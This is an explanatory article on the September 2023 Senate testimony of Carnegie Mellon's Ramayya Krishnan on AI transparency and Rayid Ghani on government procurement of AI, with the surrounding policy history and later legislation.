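# Ramayya Krishnan and Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon: their Senate testimony on AI in September 2023

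## Carnegie Mellon and AI policy before September 2023

Ramayya Krishnan and Rayid Ghani, professors at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, testified to the US Senate on artificial intelligence in the same week of September 2023. Krishnan, then dean of the university's Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, spoke to a Commerce subcommittee on 12 September about what companies that develop AI should have to disclose. Two days later Ghani, who teaches in Heinz College and in the Machine Learning Department, spoke to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs about how government agencies should buy AI systems. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and senators were collecting ideas for one.

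Much of what the two men proposed had come up earlier at their university. Both had put their names to a Carnegie Mellon policy memo in January 2023. That July, the university hosted a workshop on managing AI risk with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards and measurement agency.

### The two witnesses

Krishnan is a management scientist. In his written testimony, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Krishnan (2023) described several decades of work on data analytics and models that help people make consequential decisions. In 2019 he was president of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research and analytics, a field that applies mathematics to problems such as scheduling staff or allocating stock. He led Heinz College, which combines information technology, data analytics and public policy. He was also founding faculty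 director of the Block Center for Technology and Society, which studies the responsible use of AI and its consequences for work, and he sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, an outside panel that advises the president.

Ghani's background is in building prediction tools for public agencies. In 2013, at the University of Chicago, he started Data Science for Social Good, a summer program whose fellows work on such tools with governments and nonprofits. In *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, Ghani (2023) listed several such projects, including ones to identify children at risk of lead poisoning, students unlikely to graduate on time, and police officers at risk of adverse incidents with the public. The projects use much the same method. Developers train a model on years of an agency's records to find which earlier facts went with which outcomes, and the model then scores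 current cases. An agency with few inspectors or counselors can start with the people with the highest scores.

A good list does not guarantee a good result, however. Ghani made this his main point when he first took the subject to Congress, on 12 February 2020, at a hearing on bias in financial services held by the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. In *Equitable Algorithms*, Ghani (2020) argued that lawmakers should judge the whole chain: the algorithm, the human decision that follows and the effect of that decision on people. A loan officer can apply a fair recommendation unfairly. A medical treatment can work better for one group than for another, so that even an unbiased model for choosing patients widens the gap between them. Ghani thought the reverse was possible too. In preliminary work with the Los Angeles City Attorney's office, his group found that the right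 plan of help could offset the disparities from a potentially biased algorithm, but the work did not show that such a system had done so in practice.

Fairness has to be defined, and someone has to choose between definitions that conflict in ways engineering cannot resolve. Philip Thomas, a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave the task force an example, printed in the House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2021). In it, a university predicts applicants' future grades. One rule requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women, and another requires the average error to be the same. The average error is the average prediction minus the average grade students earn, so if men and women earn different average grades, making their average predictions equal makes their average errors unequal.

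Ghani's rule of thumb was to watch for people wrongly flagged when a decision is punitive, such as denying a loan, and for people in need who are missed when it is meant to help, such as forgiving a loan. He asked that policymakers and the people a system affects help settle such questions, rather than leaving them to developers alone.

He also advised against a new federal agency for AI. He thought existing regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, should extend their rules to AI-assisted decisions and pay more attention to outcomes. Another of his 2020 recommendations concerned requests for proposals, the documents in which an agency tells vendors what it wants and how it will judge their bids. He built his Senate testimony around this recommendation three years later.

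### The Software Engineering Institute and CERT

The federal government had turned to Carnegie Mellon on computing for decades. The university runs the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research and development center, which is an outside body the government pays to do long-term technical work. DARPA (1988), the Defense Department research agency that then sponsored the institute, said the institute's goal was to get new software technology into defense systems faster.

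The institute's best-known creation, the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), grew out of the response to a self-copying program by Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell. The program began to spread across the early internet on 2 November 1988 and hit about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015). William Scherlis and Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering queries for DARPA and coordinating researchers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Neither wanted to do it again, and Scherlis wrote to the head of the agency proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team". On 14 November Craig Fields, a DARPA deputy director, ran into Larry Druffel, then the institute's head, and the two came to an agreement. DARPA announced CERT on 13 December, with its coordination center in Pittsburgh.

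CERT's first job was to quickly connect experts, affected users and government authorities during an attack. Between emergencies, it was to help find and repair security weaknesses and make users more careful. DARPA reasoned that no single organization could keep experts on every kind of computer and network, so the center would coordinate outside experts. DARPA also intended CERT to be a prototype for similar centers in other computing communities, and gave NIST a leading part in setting them up. CERT remains part of the institute and still coordinates the handling of software vulnerabilities.

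Krishnan modeled the AI response team he proposed to the Senate on this, including the pairing of a federally funded center with NIST. The comparison is useful but imperfect. A worm exploits particular flaws in code, which a vendor can usually patch once an expert has found them. There is no such direct fix for a biased or unreliable prediction, because it may have no single cause.

### The Block Center's memo

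The memo that both witnesses cited, the Block Center's *Toward AI Accountability* (2023), discusses this difficulty throughout. Krishnan and Ghani were among its 14 co-authors. The memo describes a "many hands" problem, in which the fault for an AI system's failure may lie in the data, the statistical modeling, the way an organization bought the system or the way it fitted the system into its work, and often lies in several of these together. A regulator that checks the components one by one can miss the fault. Examining the trained model doesn't help much either, because even specialists struggle to work out why it makes a particular error.

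American law, the group argued, was poorly suited to this. It covered AI field by field, acted mostly after harm had occurred and gave businesses no precise process to follow, which some of them exploited. The group did not want to discard industry's own standards. It wanted federal rules that went further, and its main recommendations were these:

- Agencies should require an impact assessment before anyone deploys an AI system, and should examine the development process separately from the finished product.
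- Developers should state what a system is for and how reliable it is under defined conditions, and the burden of producing evidence should fall on industry.
- Above a set level of risk, audits should be compulsory, with strong protection for trade secrets and sensitive data.
- The government should publish ratings of how well companies comply.
- Congress should pay for research, for the training of auditors and for technical staff at enforcement agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission.
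- Affected communities should have a say from the choice of a system's objective onward.

One sentence, on standards for intended uses and measures of reliability, reappeared almost word for word in Krishnan's testimony eight months later.

The memo suggests limiting liability to harms from a system's intended use, as the developer defines that use. A company could then reduce its liability by writing a narrow definition, which is odd for a paper about accountability. The memo's description of existing law is also hard to reconcile with what Ghani told the House in 2020. He complained then that regulators looked at inputs and processes and too little at outcomes, while the memo describes current law as concentrating on outcomes and neglecting process. Both texts still call for scrutiny of how a system came about as well as what it does.

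### The AI Risk Management Framework

For its definition of AI the memo relied on a draft from NIST, which released the finished document on 26 January 2023. Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The NIST *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a guide for any organization that designs, buys or uses AI, in any sector. It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and it divides the work of managing risk into four functions. A city that is considering software to rank its streets for repair might go through them like this:

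- **Govern.** The city decides who answers for the software, trains them, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and plans how it would retire one. This function runs through the others.
- **Map.** Staff write down what the software is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. They should then know enough to decide whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure.** They test the software before use and regularly afterward, for instance by comparing the repairs it recommends in rich and poor neighborhoods.
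- **Manage.** They rank the risks they have found and decide what to do about each.

The framework is voluntary, and an organization may adopt some parts and skip others. NIST did not set the amount of risk that anyone should accept, so two cities could follow the framework carefully and tolerate quite different harms. NIST also had no evidence at publication that the framework made AI systems more trustworthy, and left that evaluation for later. Krishnan's first recommendation to the Senate was that Congress make the framework compulsory for federal agencies. This would oblige agencies to go through the process without limiting the risk they could accept.

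The online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* defines a profile as an application of the framework's functions to a particular setting, based on the user's requirements, resources and tolerance for risk. NIST released a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, in July 2024. It published a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026, according to its overview page, *AI Risk Management Framework*. By mid-2026 NIST was also revising the framework itself. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had instructed the agency to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

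While NIST was drafting the framework, Ghani sat on a panel about its Map function at a NIST workshop. In July 2023 the Block Center and NIST brought government officials, companies and researchers to Carnegie Mellon's Pittsburgh campus for two days to discuss how organizations could use the finished framework. The organizers included Ghani and his colleagues Jodi Forlizzi and Hoda Heidari, according to the university's *CMU and NIST Team To Manage AI Risk*, and the Block Center promised to fund faculty research on ideas from the event.

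The road-repair case comes from that workshop. City employees had noticed that their software tended to favor streets in the wealthiest neighborhoods, and the developers would not share their code. Participants also discussed a hotel scheduling system that ignored housekeepers' safety and seniority, and banks that wanted an alternative to credit scores for people without accounts. Another case involved a vendor that trimmed police body-camera footage, possibly with AI that could cut something important. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, presented a model for allocating about 800 shelter beds among close to a thousand homeless people. The county had outside reviewers check the model for fairness.

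The Block Center's *Operationalizing the NIST AI RMF Framework*, a November 2023 white paper that Ghani co-authored, used the county to illustrate the Govern function. This is thin evidence for the framework, because the county had launched its new approach in 2020, well before the framework existed. The case shows that careful agencies already did some of what NIST recommends. The road-repair case is more informative, because the city had bought something it could not inspect. Participants saw purchasing as the point where a government can insist on access and testing, and the white paper made procurement guidelines one of its four themes. Ghani had made the same argument to the Senate two months before the white paper came out.

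### The week of the hearings

In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI safety from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The commitments included work on watermarks, which are signals in AI-generated content that a detection tool can read. In April, Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn, the chair and senior Republican of the subcommittee that heard Krishnan, had written to technology companies to ask how they were using the NIST framework. Hickenlooper said at the hearing that the replies showed the framework was helping, though these were the companies' own accounts.

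Blackburn called the week of the hearing "AI Week on the Hill", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record, *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A Judiciary hearing on AI took place the same afternoon as the Commerce hearing. On 13 September Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, brought technology executives and other guests to a forum for senators. Unlike the committee hearings, which left a public record, the forum was closed to the press and the public.

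A witness first contributes to that record through written testimony, a prepared statement that can be as detailed as the witness likes. At the hearing the witness summarizes it aloud, usually in about five minutes, and takes questions. Senators may send further questions in writing afterward, and the committee prints the replies with the transcript as written answers for the record. Krishnan answered six senators this way, including Brian Schatz and Ted Cruz, who are not listed as present at the hearing.

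## Krishnan's testimony on AI transparency, 12 September 2023

Krishnan's main complaint was that the leading AI companies would not disclose what data they had trained their models on, where it came from or how they had tried to prevent harmful answers. Organizations were meanwhile considering the technology for health care, recruiting and criminal justice. In his written statement, Krishnan told the Commerce subcommittee that this secrecy threatened privacy and security, let copyrighted work go unpaid for, and exposed people to biased or unreliable decisions. Speaking for himself and not for NAIAC, he asked Congress to do four things:

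- Require all federal agencies to use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.
- Require audited documentation of training data, and an independent report on any AI system before its use in high-stakes settings.
- Require all AI models that produce content to label it, with a tool that detects the label.
- Set up an emergency response team for AI, modeled on CERT.

He added that these measures would depend partly on better training in AI skills and on help for workers, such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one.

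Three other witnesses testified with Krishnan. Victoria Espinel ran BSA, a trade association of business software companies that includes Microsoft and IBM. Rob Strayer was head of policy at the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another industry group. Sam Gregory ran WITNESS, a human rights organization that has worked on faked audio and video since 2018. All of them favored some form of transparency, but they disagreed about how much Congress should require and who should check companies' disclosures.

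### The framework as a duty for agencies

Krishnan's first recommendation, that agencies apply the framework whenever they design, buy, use or manage AI, met the least resistance. Espinel told the subcommittee that BSA supported this, including in procurement. In a written statement, Espinel gave the precedent of NIST's cybersecurity framework, which federal agencies have had to use since 2017. Strayer said in a statement that ITI had already encouraged the White House to explore putting the AI framework into federal contracts.

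The framework sets no limit on risk, but Krishnan wrote after the hearing that its profiles are a way to set acceptable thresholds for a given use. A profile for software that screens benefit claims might, for example, cap the share of eligible people the software may wrongly reject. Krishnan did not say who would choose such thresholds.

Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, said at the hearing that he had already written an amendment to that year's defense bill with the same requirement. On 2 November he and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Jerry Moran, *Sens. Moran, Warner Introduce Legislation to Establish AI Guidelines for Federal Government* (2023), includes endorsements from Microsoft, the software company Workday and the Princeton computer scientist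 Arvind Narayanan. It mentions neither Krishnan nor the hearing. Krishnan supported an existing idea, and there is no good reason to credit him with the bill.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a House version in January 2024. It would have required the White House budget office to give agencies access to specialists in AI risk and to issue guidance requiring them to follow the framework, ExecutiveGov (2024) reported. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. On 14 May 2026 Lieu introduced a new version, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026*, which went to the House Science Committee. The committee took up ten AI bills on 25 June. Lofgren (2026), its senior Democrat, listed bills in her opening statement, and Lieu's was not among them. A broader bill from Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte includes federal AI risk management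 among its six priorities, according to PYMNTS.

### Training data and independent testing

Krishnan's second recommendation was about what he called the AI pipeline, which runs from training data to a model to the application built on it. He wanted two separate documents because they answer different questions.

The first would describe the data, including where it came from, whether the source was public or private, and what right the developer had to use it. The developer would also have to name the standards it used to look for bias and show the analysis. Owners could refuse to let automated programs copy their web pages, and could keep material already collected out of future training. An outside auditor would verify the document, as accountants verify financial statements. Krishnan compared the document to a nutrition label. In written answers, he said that the "model cards" companies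 already published described their data only in general terms and followed no standard template.

The second document, the model validation report, would cover how well the finished system works. NIST would write standards for fields such as health care, recruiting and criminal justice, covering intended uses, test data and measures of reliability. An auditor would test the system against those standards before anyone put it to use. Krishnan compared this to an "underwriters lab", after the organization that tests electrical goods for safety. A hospital buying diagnostic software could then see how accurate the software was under stated conditions, which a list of training data would not show.

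Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked which uses counted as high-risk. Krishnan named autonomous vehicles, health care, hiring and housing, and agreed that national security belonged on the list. His test was whether a mistake would harm individuals or society, particularly where AI allocates something scarce. That is a reasonable starting point, but a statute would need a tighter definition because that definition would determine who has to pay for an audit.

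Espinel also wanted Congress to act quickly. Her plan would require companies to run risk management programs, assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and certify publicly that they had done so. The main difference from Krishnan's proposal is that a company's own staff would carry out the assessment. In written answers, she said that internal teams can consider information that would raise trade-secret or privacy problems if outsiders saw it. But an auditor bound to confidentiality could see much of the same material, and a company's certification of its own work gives customers little assurance. Her plan is stronger on companies that use AI, because it gives them and developers separate duties, while Krishnan's documentation requirements fall mainly on developers. A bank, for example, knows which loans it made and to whom, but the developer of its software may not.

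Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, compared impact assessments to federal environmental reviews, which he said averaged more than 600 pages and four and a half years. Espinel answered that Congress could confine the assessments to a short list of topics, including a system's intended use, its known limits, its main risks and how the developer had tested it. That would address their length, but she offered none of the concrete evidence Cruz had also requested about the effect on small, medium and large businesses.

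Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, made the sharpest criticism of Krishnan's plan in a letter included in the hearing record. He argued that auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing accounts because there is no agreed measure of the right amount of safety or privacy. Some systems also change weekly or even daily, so an audit could be out of date before it was finished. He preferred voluntary standards and existing law, with more attention to what systems do than to how developers build them.

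This objection is weaker against the data document than against the validation report. An auditor can check whether a developer had a license for a set of photographs. An auditor can also measure how often a system makes mistakes on a fixed test, though someone else has to decide what error rate is acceptable. Thierer's point about speed is harder to answer. Krishnan called for standards for continuous monitoring but did not say how large a change to a system should trigger a new report.

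Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, warned that making AI easier to explain can make it less accurate. She also thought AI should face the same standard as human decision-makers, who cannot always explain themselves either. The first objection mostly does not apply to Krishnan's proposals, since an auditor can check records and measure errors without making the model simpler. Omaar also cited a 2022 paper that found no systematic study of how common the trade-off is. On the second, there is a fair reason to test widely used software more formally than doctors, because a flaw in it can recur in every hospital that buys it, while the mistakes a doctor tends to make affect that doctor's patients.

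#### Artists and publishers

Senator Hickenlooper asked what rights people have over AI developers' use of their creative work. Krishnan described the conflict rather than the existing law. He said artists put work online to earn money from it, and a model trained on that work can produce imitations that take the income away. He suggested a University of Chicago tool that alters an image in ways people cannot see but that stop a model from learning the artist's style. A developer who wanted the original image would have to buy a license.

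The tool might help protect new work, but it can't protect pictures that developers have already copied, and it leaves the effort to the artist. Krishnan's written proposal to let owners withdraw material went further. He set a higher standard for chatbot conversations, where he wanted companies to get permission before training on what people type. He did not explain why photographers should have to opt out instead.

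Maria Cantwell, who chaired the full committee, raised a similar problem for news publishers, arguing that technology companies were taking revenue that belonged to newspapers. Krishnan agreed that developers should declare their use of news archives and pay fairly for it. He was less sure whether chatbots send readers to newspapers or keep them away, and called for research on this.

#### What the law now requires

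Congress has not made developers document their training data, but a California law signed in September 2024 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of the data they used. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. The European Union's AI Act requires a public summary from companies that provide general-purpose models. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Neither law requires an outside audit of the summary, so both provide something like Krishnan's nutrition label without the verification he wanted.

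The federal proposal closest to Krishnan's call for independent testing is Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, which he introduced with Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, in July 2024 and again in 2025. Congress has not passed it. The bill would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems, whereas Krishnan had asked for compulsory reports. Hickenlooper had heard Krishnan argue for independent validation, but that alone does not show where he got the idea.

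### Labels and detectors

Besides watermarks, developers can label AI-generated content with provenance information, an attached record of how a file was made and changed. The best-known standard comes from an industry coalition called C2PA. Krishnan wanted Congress to require watermarks and provenance information from closed models, which only their developers control, and from open ones, which anyone can download and alter. He meant the labels to help developers as well as consumers, because models learn from material on the internet, and a growing share of AI output in that material can affect how well they perform. He acknowledged that labeling text remained difficult.

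A universal rule is hardest to apply to open models, because a law can require a developer to release a model with a watermark but can't do much about an anonymous user who deletes it. In a written question to Gregory, Hickenlooper mentioned a recent incident in which changing a single line of open-source code had removed image watermarks.

Krishnan told senators at the hearing that Congress should require labels from every model. In his written answers afterward, he still called a requirement an important step, but added that some open models would never comply and that voluntary adoption by all the major developers "will be a major step forward." Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had asked him whether labels should be compulsory for all AI-generated content. Krishnan did not say yes or no, but proposed adding a code of conduct that an agency could enforce, such as the Federal Election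 Commission in the case of elections. A law for large companies that tolerated some unlabeled content would be a sensible compromise between his two positions, but he didn't propose one. It is unclear from the record how much compulsion he wanted.

Krishnan gave a weaker answer to Cruz, who asked how often the best tools wrongly identify authentic images as AI-generated. He repeated his case for labels and listed four research papers, but gave no rate. Even with a 1% error rate, a social network that checked a million genuine photographs would flag 10,000 of them as fakes.

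Part of the difficulty is that "detector" can mean two different tools. One looks for a known watermark, while the other estimates whether AI made an unlabeled picture, which involves much more guesswork. Krishnan told Schatz that the second kind sometimes flags real pictures and sometimes misses AI-made ones. He added that platforms would probably also need user complaints and oversight boards, an answer he could have given Cruz as well.

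#### Gregory's conditions

Gregory supported labels and argued that they should record how AI contributed to a piece of content, but should not have to identify the person who made it. Otherwise, an authoritarian government could use the system to track journalists and dissidents. He thought labeling should always be optional for material made without AI, and in written answers he advised against a blanket rule for audiovisual AI. Krishnan did not say whether labels could carry a creator's name.

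The strongest reply to Gregory is that if labels are optional and most genuine photographs have none, a picture without a label could be an ordinary snapshot or a fake whose watermark someone has removed. Gregory did not claim that provenance would settle such cases. He said WITNESS often saw people dismiss real recordings as AI-generated, and he wanted the government to help get detection tools to journalists and election officials.

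Two think tanks objected to visible notices. Omaar pointed out that a notice on an email could defeat the purpose of asking AI to write it, and Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute expected people to ignore notices that appeared on almost everything. Krishnan's wording is open to this objection because he made no exception for low-risk content. A watermark that only software can read would avoid most of the nuisance, but it would help only people who have the software. ITIF wanted NIST to support provenance standards, so its position on the technology was fairly close to Krishnan's.

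#### Labeling laws since the hearing

Several AI bills were already before Congress when Krishnan testified. In July 2023, Schatz and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had introduced the AI Labeling Act, which called for visible labels and embedded information. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, told the hearing that she and three colleagues had just introduced a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated political advertising. Neither bill passed in that Congress.

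In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a newer bill, the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act. Its sponsor, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, said it would help people know when they are viewing or interacting with AI-generated content (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026). The bill would still need to pass both chambers.

California's AI Transparency Act, also signed in September 2024, comes closest to what Krishnan described. It requires large providers of generative AI to put a hidden label in images, video and audio, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. It does not cover text. Legislators later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Act requires machine-readable marking of AI output, including text, from the same date, although a later amendment gave systems already on the market a short extension. Gregory told the hearing where Krishnan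 testified that the draft AI Act already contained labeling rules, so Europe did not get the idea from Krishnan.

### An emergency team, and who should regulate

Krishnan's last recommendation was an AI version of CERT to handle problems that no one catches in advance. It would connect developers with the organizations that use their systems, catalog incidents, record vulnerabilities, test models, recommend fixes and spread good practice. Volunteers and nonprofits already kept some records of AI failures, but he thought the job needed a permanent institution that could handle both classified work and public reports, and respond to threats to companies, civilian agencies and the military. He said Congress could set it up quickly by using NIST and existing federally funded centers such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

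Krishnan also thought the new team would help address the limits of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release. He told Hickenlooper in writing that the term had no clear definition and that recent exercises focused too narrowly on tricking chatbots with clever prompts. He said testers should also look for ordinary errors and for attacks such as data poisoning, where someone plants corrupt examples in the training data. He also wanted them to study the effects of the whole system, including the people who act on its output. After release, the new team would investigate failures and pass the findings to developers so they could update their models.

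This leaves open which agency would enforce the rules. Strayer thought Congress should first check how far existing law covers AI. Civil rights law, for example, prohibits discrimination in hiring whether or not a computer makes the choice, and consumer protection law prohibits deception. He favored new legislation only where a specific harm fell outside such laws, and he did not want transparency rules to expose source code or trade secrets. Cruz took a similar view and urged Congress to "pause before we regulate."

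Existing law may well prohibit the harm but still be hard to use. A rejected job applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone how it performs for people like her. Espinel made a similar point in reply to Cruz, saying that a mandatory assessment can help a company discover that its system may be breaking an existing law. Strayer's review of the gaps would still be useful, but it would not produce evidence that a particular system may be breaking the law.

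Krishnan wanted to keep the existing regulators and add a new body. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked about his bill for a federal commission on digital platforms, Krishnan answered that agencies such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission should keep policing AI in their own fields, with more money and expertise. He said a new commission would coordinate AI standards with other countries and give foreign governments a single point of contact. His proposal was more modest than a general AI regulator. Like Ghani in 2020, he favored strengthening existing agencies, though Ghani had advised Congress not to create a new one.

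Either arrangement would need staff who understand the technology. Young expected the government to need far more of them, and Hickenlooper said that graduates in technical fields could immediately get well-paid jobs elsewhere. Krishnan suggested a scholarship program for AI students who agree to work for the government afterward.

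## Ghani's testimony on government purchasing of AI, 14 September 2023

Ghani told the Homeland Security committee that agencies could prevent many of AI's harms before they signed a contract. More than half of the AI tools in federal use came from commercial vendors, according to the committee's chairman, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. An agency has limited control over a product someone else designed, so it needs to ask for the right thing at the start. Ghani thought policymakers had paid too little attention to purchasing and to scoping, which means defining the problem, the goals and the people affected before deciding whether to buy AI.

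Four other witnesses testified with him: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Devaki Raj, co-founder of the image-analysis startup CrowdAI; William Roberts, a former head of acquisition at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; and the journalist Michael Shellenberger. Roberts, who had spent four years buying AI for the military, agreed with Ghani's starting point. He said agencies are really buying an improvement to their mission, never AI itself.

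### Deciding what a system is for

Ghani complained that organizations often shop for "AI" before working out what problem they have or whether AI would help. He gave the example of software that matches unemployed people with training programs. Its main requirements come from the program it serves rather than from computer science: it should help more people find jobs, avoid widening existing gaps between groups, and help counselors do their work.

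The buyer also has to state these goals because an AI system optimizes whatever its developers tell it to. Developers make hundreds of design choices, and if the agency has not said what it wants, the developers end up setting its policy. Ghani thought agencies should specify which mistakes are worse and by how much.

His example was lending. To illustrate why the costs of errors matter, using invented numbers, suppose two systems assess the same 1,000 loan applicants. System A misses 40 people who will default and refuses 50 who would have repaid. System B misses 20 defaulters but refuses 120 good borrowers. If both kinds of error cost the same, A is better, with 90 errors to B's 140. If a missed default costs *c* times as much as a wrong refusal, A's errors cost 40*c* + 50 and B's cost 20*c* + 120. The totals are equal when *c* is 3.5, and B is better above that.

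Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lender loses $10,000 on each default and $2,000 on each good borrower it turns away. It should choose B, whose errors cost $440,000 against A's $500,000. But if a public loan program also counts a $2,000 loss to each good borrower it refuses, A becomes the better choice, at $600,000 against $680,000. The choice between the same two systems therefore depends on the buyer's values. Ghani also wanted buyers to consider whether an error should count differently for people of different incomes, races, genders or levels of education. He argued that loan officers already make such judgments, but implicitly and inconsistently.

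Raj described a similar problem in a real system, a model CrowdAI built to find remote airstrips that drug traffickers used in South America. The model found all of them, but it also flagged so many dirt roads that it hindered intelligence analysts. It would have scored perfectly under a contract that rewarded only the share of airstrips found.

### What Ghani asked for

Ghani set out five steps for building a responsible system, and wanted the purchasing process to hold vendors accountable at each one:

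1. Define the policy goals and social outcomes with the people involved.
2. Translate them into technical requirements.
3. Build a system that meets the requirements, and document the design choices.
4. Run a trial before deployment to check that the system achieves the original goals.
5. Keep evaluating the system, including the human decisions that follow from its output, for as long as it is in use.

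He then made four recommendations to help agencies do this. One was to tie each purchase to a specific use, because a system that works well and fairly in one setting may work badly or unfairly in another. He also wanted common requirements and templates for requests for proposals, so that each agency would not have to start from scratch.

These two ideas are in tension, and Peters asked how much agencies could standardize. Ghani answered with a rule of thumb, calling it "an 80-20 thing". Every agency can ask how a vendor built and tested its system and whom the system fails. The remaining 20 percent contains most of the difficult decisions because it concerns the values of a particular service. These include whether the service exists mainly to save money or to improve people's lives, and who decides when those goals conflict.

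The templates would also include an initial phase in which developers, agency staff and affected communities work out the system's goals. This is sensible for a complicated project, but if the goals emerge only after the agency has hired a vendor, the agency has to compare bids without knowing exactly what it wants. Ghani did not address this problem. One solution would be a separate, smaller contract for working out the goals.

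His third recommendation was to involve affected communities from the beginning and to keep consulting them. The fourth was to give purchasing staff training, better processes and software that could help them write requests for proposals and evaluate the responses. Staff would also set dates on which systems expire unless the agency renews them. Ghani wanted this training to teach staff to avoid several common traps:

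- unnecessarily long contracts
- systems that cannot take in new or outside data
- systems that cannot export data for use elsewhere
- software that does not work with other common government systems
- products that an agency cannot adapt as its needs change
- hidden charges for expanding or customizing a system
- too much attention to measures such as uptime, the share of time a system is running, and too little to effectiveness or equity

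He illustrated the last trap with his own work on software meant to identify police officers at risk of using unjustified force. Requests for proposals covered uptime and whether people could log in, but not whether the system reduced police shootings. Measuring that would be harder than Ghani made it sound, because shootings are rare enough that a single department might wait years for a clear result. But a department could still track more common events, such as complaints about force, and it would learn almost nothing about complaints or shootings from uptime.

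Peters also asked about auditing. Ghani described four checks that he wanted agencies to plan for in the purchase and repeat over time: whether the agency has chosen the right values, whether the vendor built the system to serve them, how the system changes the decisions of the people who use it, and what happens to the public as a result. These checks go further than the validation report Krishnan had proposed two days earlier, for which a system would be tested before use. Even if a benefits office bought an accurate model, its staff might ignore the warnings about one group of claimants and act on the warnings about another.

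Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether companies should have a legal duty to tell people when AI is making decisions about them. He was concerned about insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of the federal health program for older people, that used AI to decide what to cover. All five witnesses supported disclosure. Ghani said it should also apply when a human makes the decision with AI's help, and that recourse mattered even more. He compared this to the notice a bank must send when it refuses a loan. He said the bank should then lend to an applicant who fixes the problem, though US law requires the bank only to give its reasons.

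### Objections at the hearing

The senior Republican on the committee, Rand Paul of Kentucky, and Shellenberger, whom he had invited, were worried about a different problem. They argued that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove lawful speech, and that AI would let the government do this far more efficiently. Paul cited a federal appeals court's finding, the week before, that officials had probably violated the First Amendment. He did not oppose better contracts, but he doubted they would help when the parties disagreed about free speech and when agencies such as DARPA would not give him documents. (The Supreme Court reversed the ruling in June 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing, and did not decide whether the officials had broken the law.)

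Ghani's proposals do not address this objection. His process helps a buyer get a system that serves its goals, and a censorship tool could pass most of his technical checks. The audit of values might expose an improper goal in an open program, but the public can't take part in a purchase it doesn't know about. That kind of abuse needs legal limits and oversight from Congress, as Shellenberger recommended.

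James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked what "responsible" AI meant. He said everyone wanted it, but no one had given him a good definition. After a long pause, Raj suggested that everyone should benefit equally, and Li said the meaning depended on the use. Ghani did not answer at that point, although much of his written testimony was about this. He would have each agency define the term for each purchase by stating its goals and the consequences of each error. A contracting officer could use such a definition, but Congress would still lack a general standard, and two agencies could follow the process and reach quite different answers.

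Lankford also opposed Peters's plan for a chief AI officer in every agency, which he compared to appointing a screwdriver representative to increase the use of screwdrivers. Ghani's advice partly addresses this concern. He told Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, that training the people who already run programs had worked better than sending in a central technical team, because no central team could learn every agency's business. He acknowledged that good training needs real problems, real data and experts, which makes it expensive and hard to expand. He suggested that agencies begin by working with universities, and his own would be an obvious candidate. The White House ordered agencies to appoint chief AI officers in 2024, and the Trump administration kept the position.

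Roberts raised the most practical difficulty, which is that once an agency has awarded a contract, people concentrate on whether the tool works, and plans for using it responsibly can get less attention. Ghani's continuous evaluation and repeated audits are meant to address this, but they depend on someone having the time and authority to carry them out. Roberts suggested including testers, ethics specialists and users in the planning, making responsible use a factor in awarding the contract, and testing for it when assessing the contractor's performance. These additions are useful because they give the vendor a financial reason to care about responsible use.

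He also warned that contracting officers learn to settle every detail before they ask for bids, a practice that does not suit AI. Raj's experience with CrowdAI's wildfire maps supports him. The maps worked well in the forests of Northern California, but the model needed retraining when fires shifted toward urban areas in the south. An agency following Ghani's advice would therefore need firm goals and a contract that lets the technical work change.

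### Federal purchasing rules since the hearing

In June 2024, Peters and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act. It would have required agencies to assess the risks of AI before buying it and to keep testing it afterward. Contracts would have had to cover data ownership, civil rights, privacy and incident reporting. The committee approved the bill that July, but it lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025. Paul has since become the committee's chairman, and Peters is its senior Democrat.

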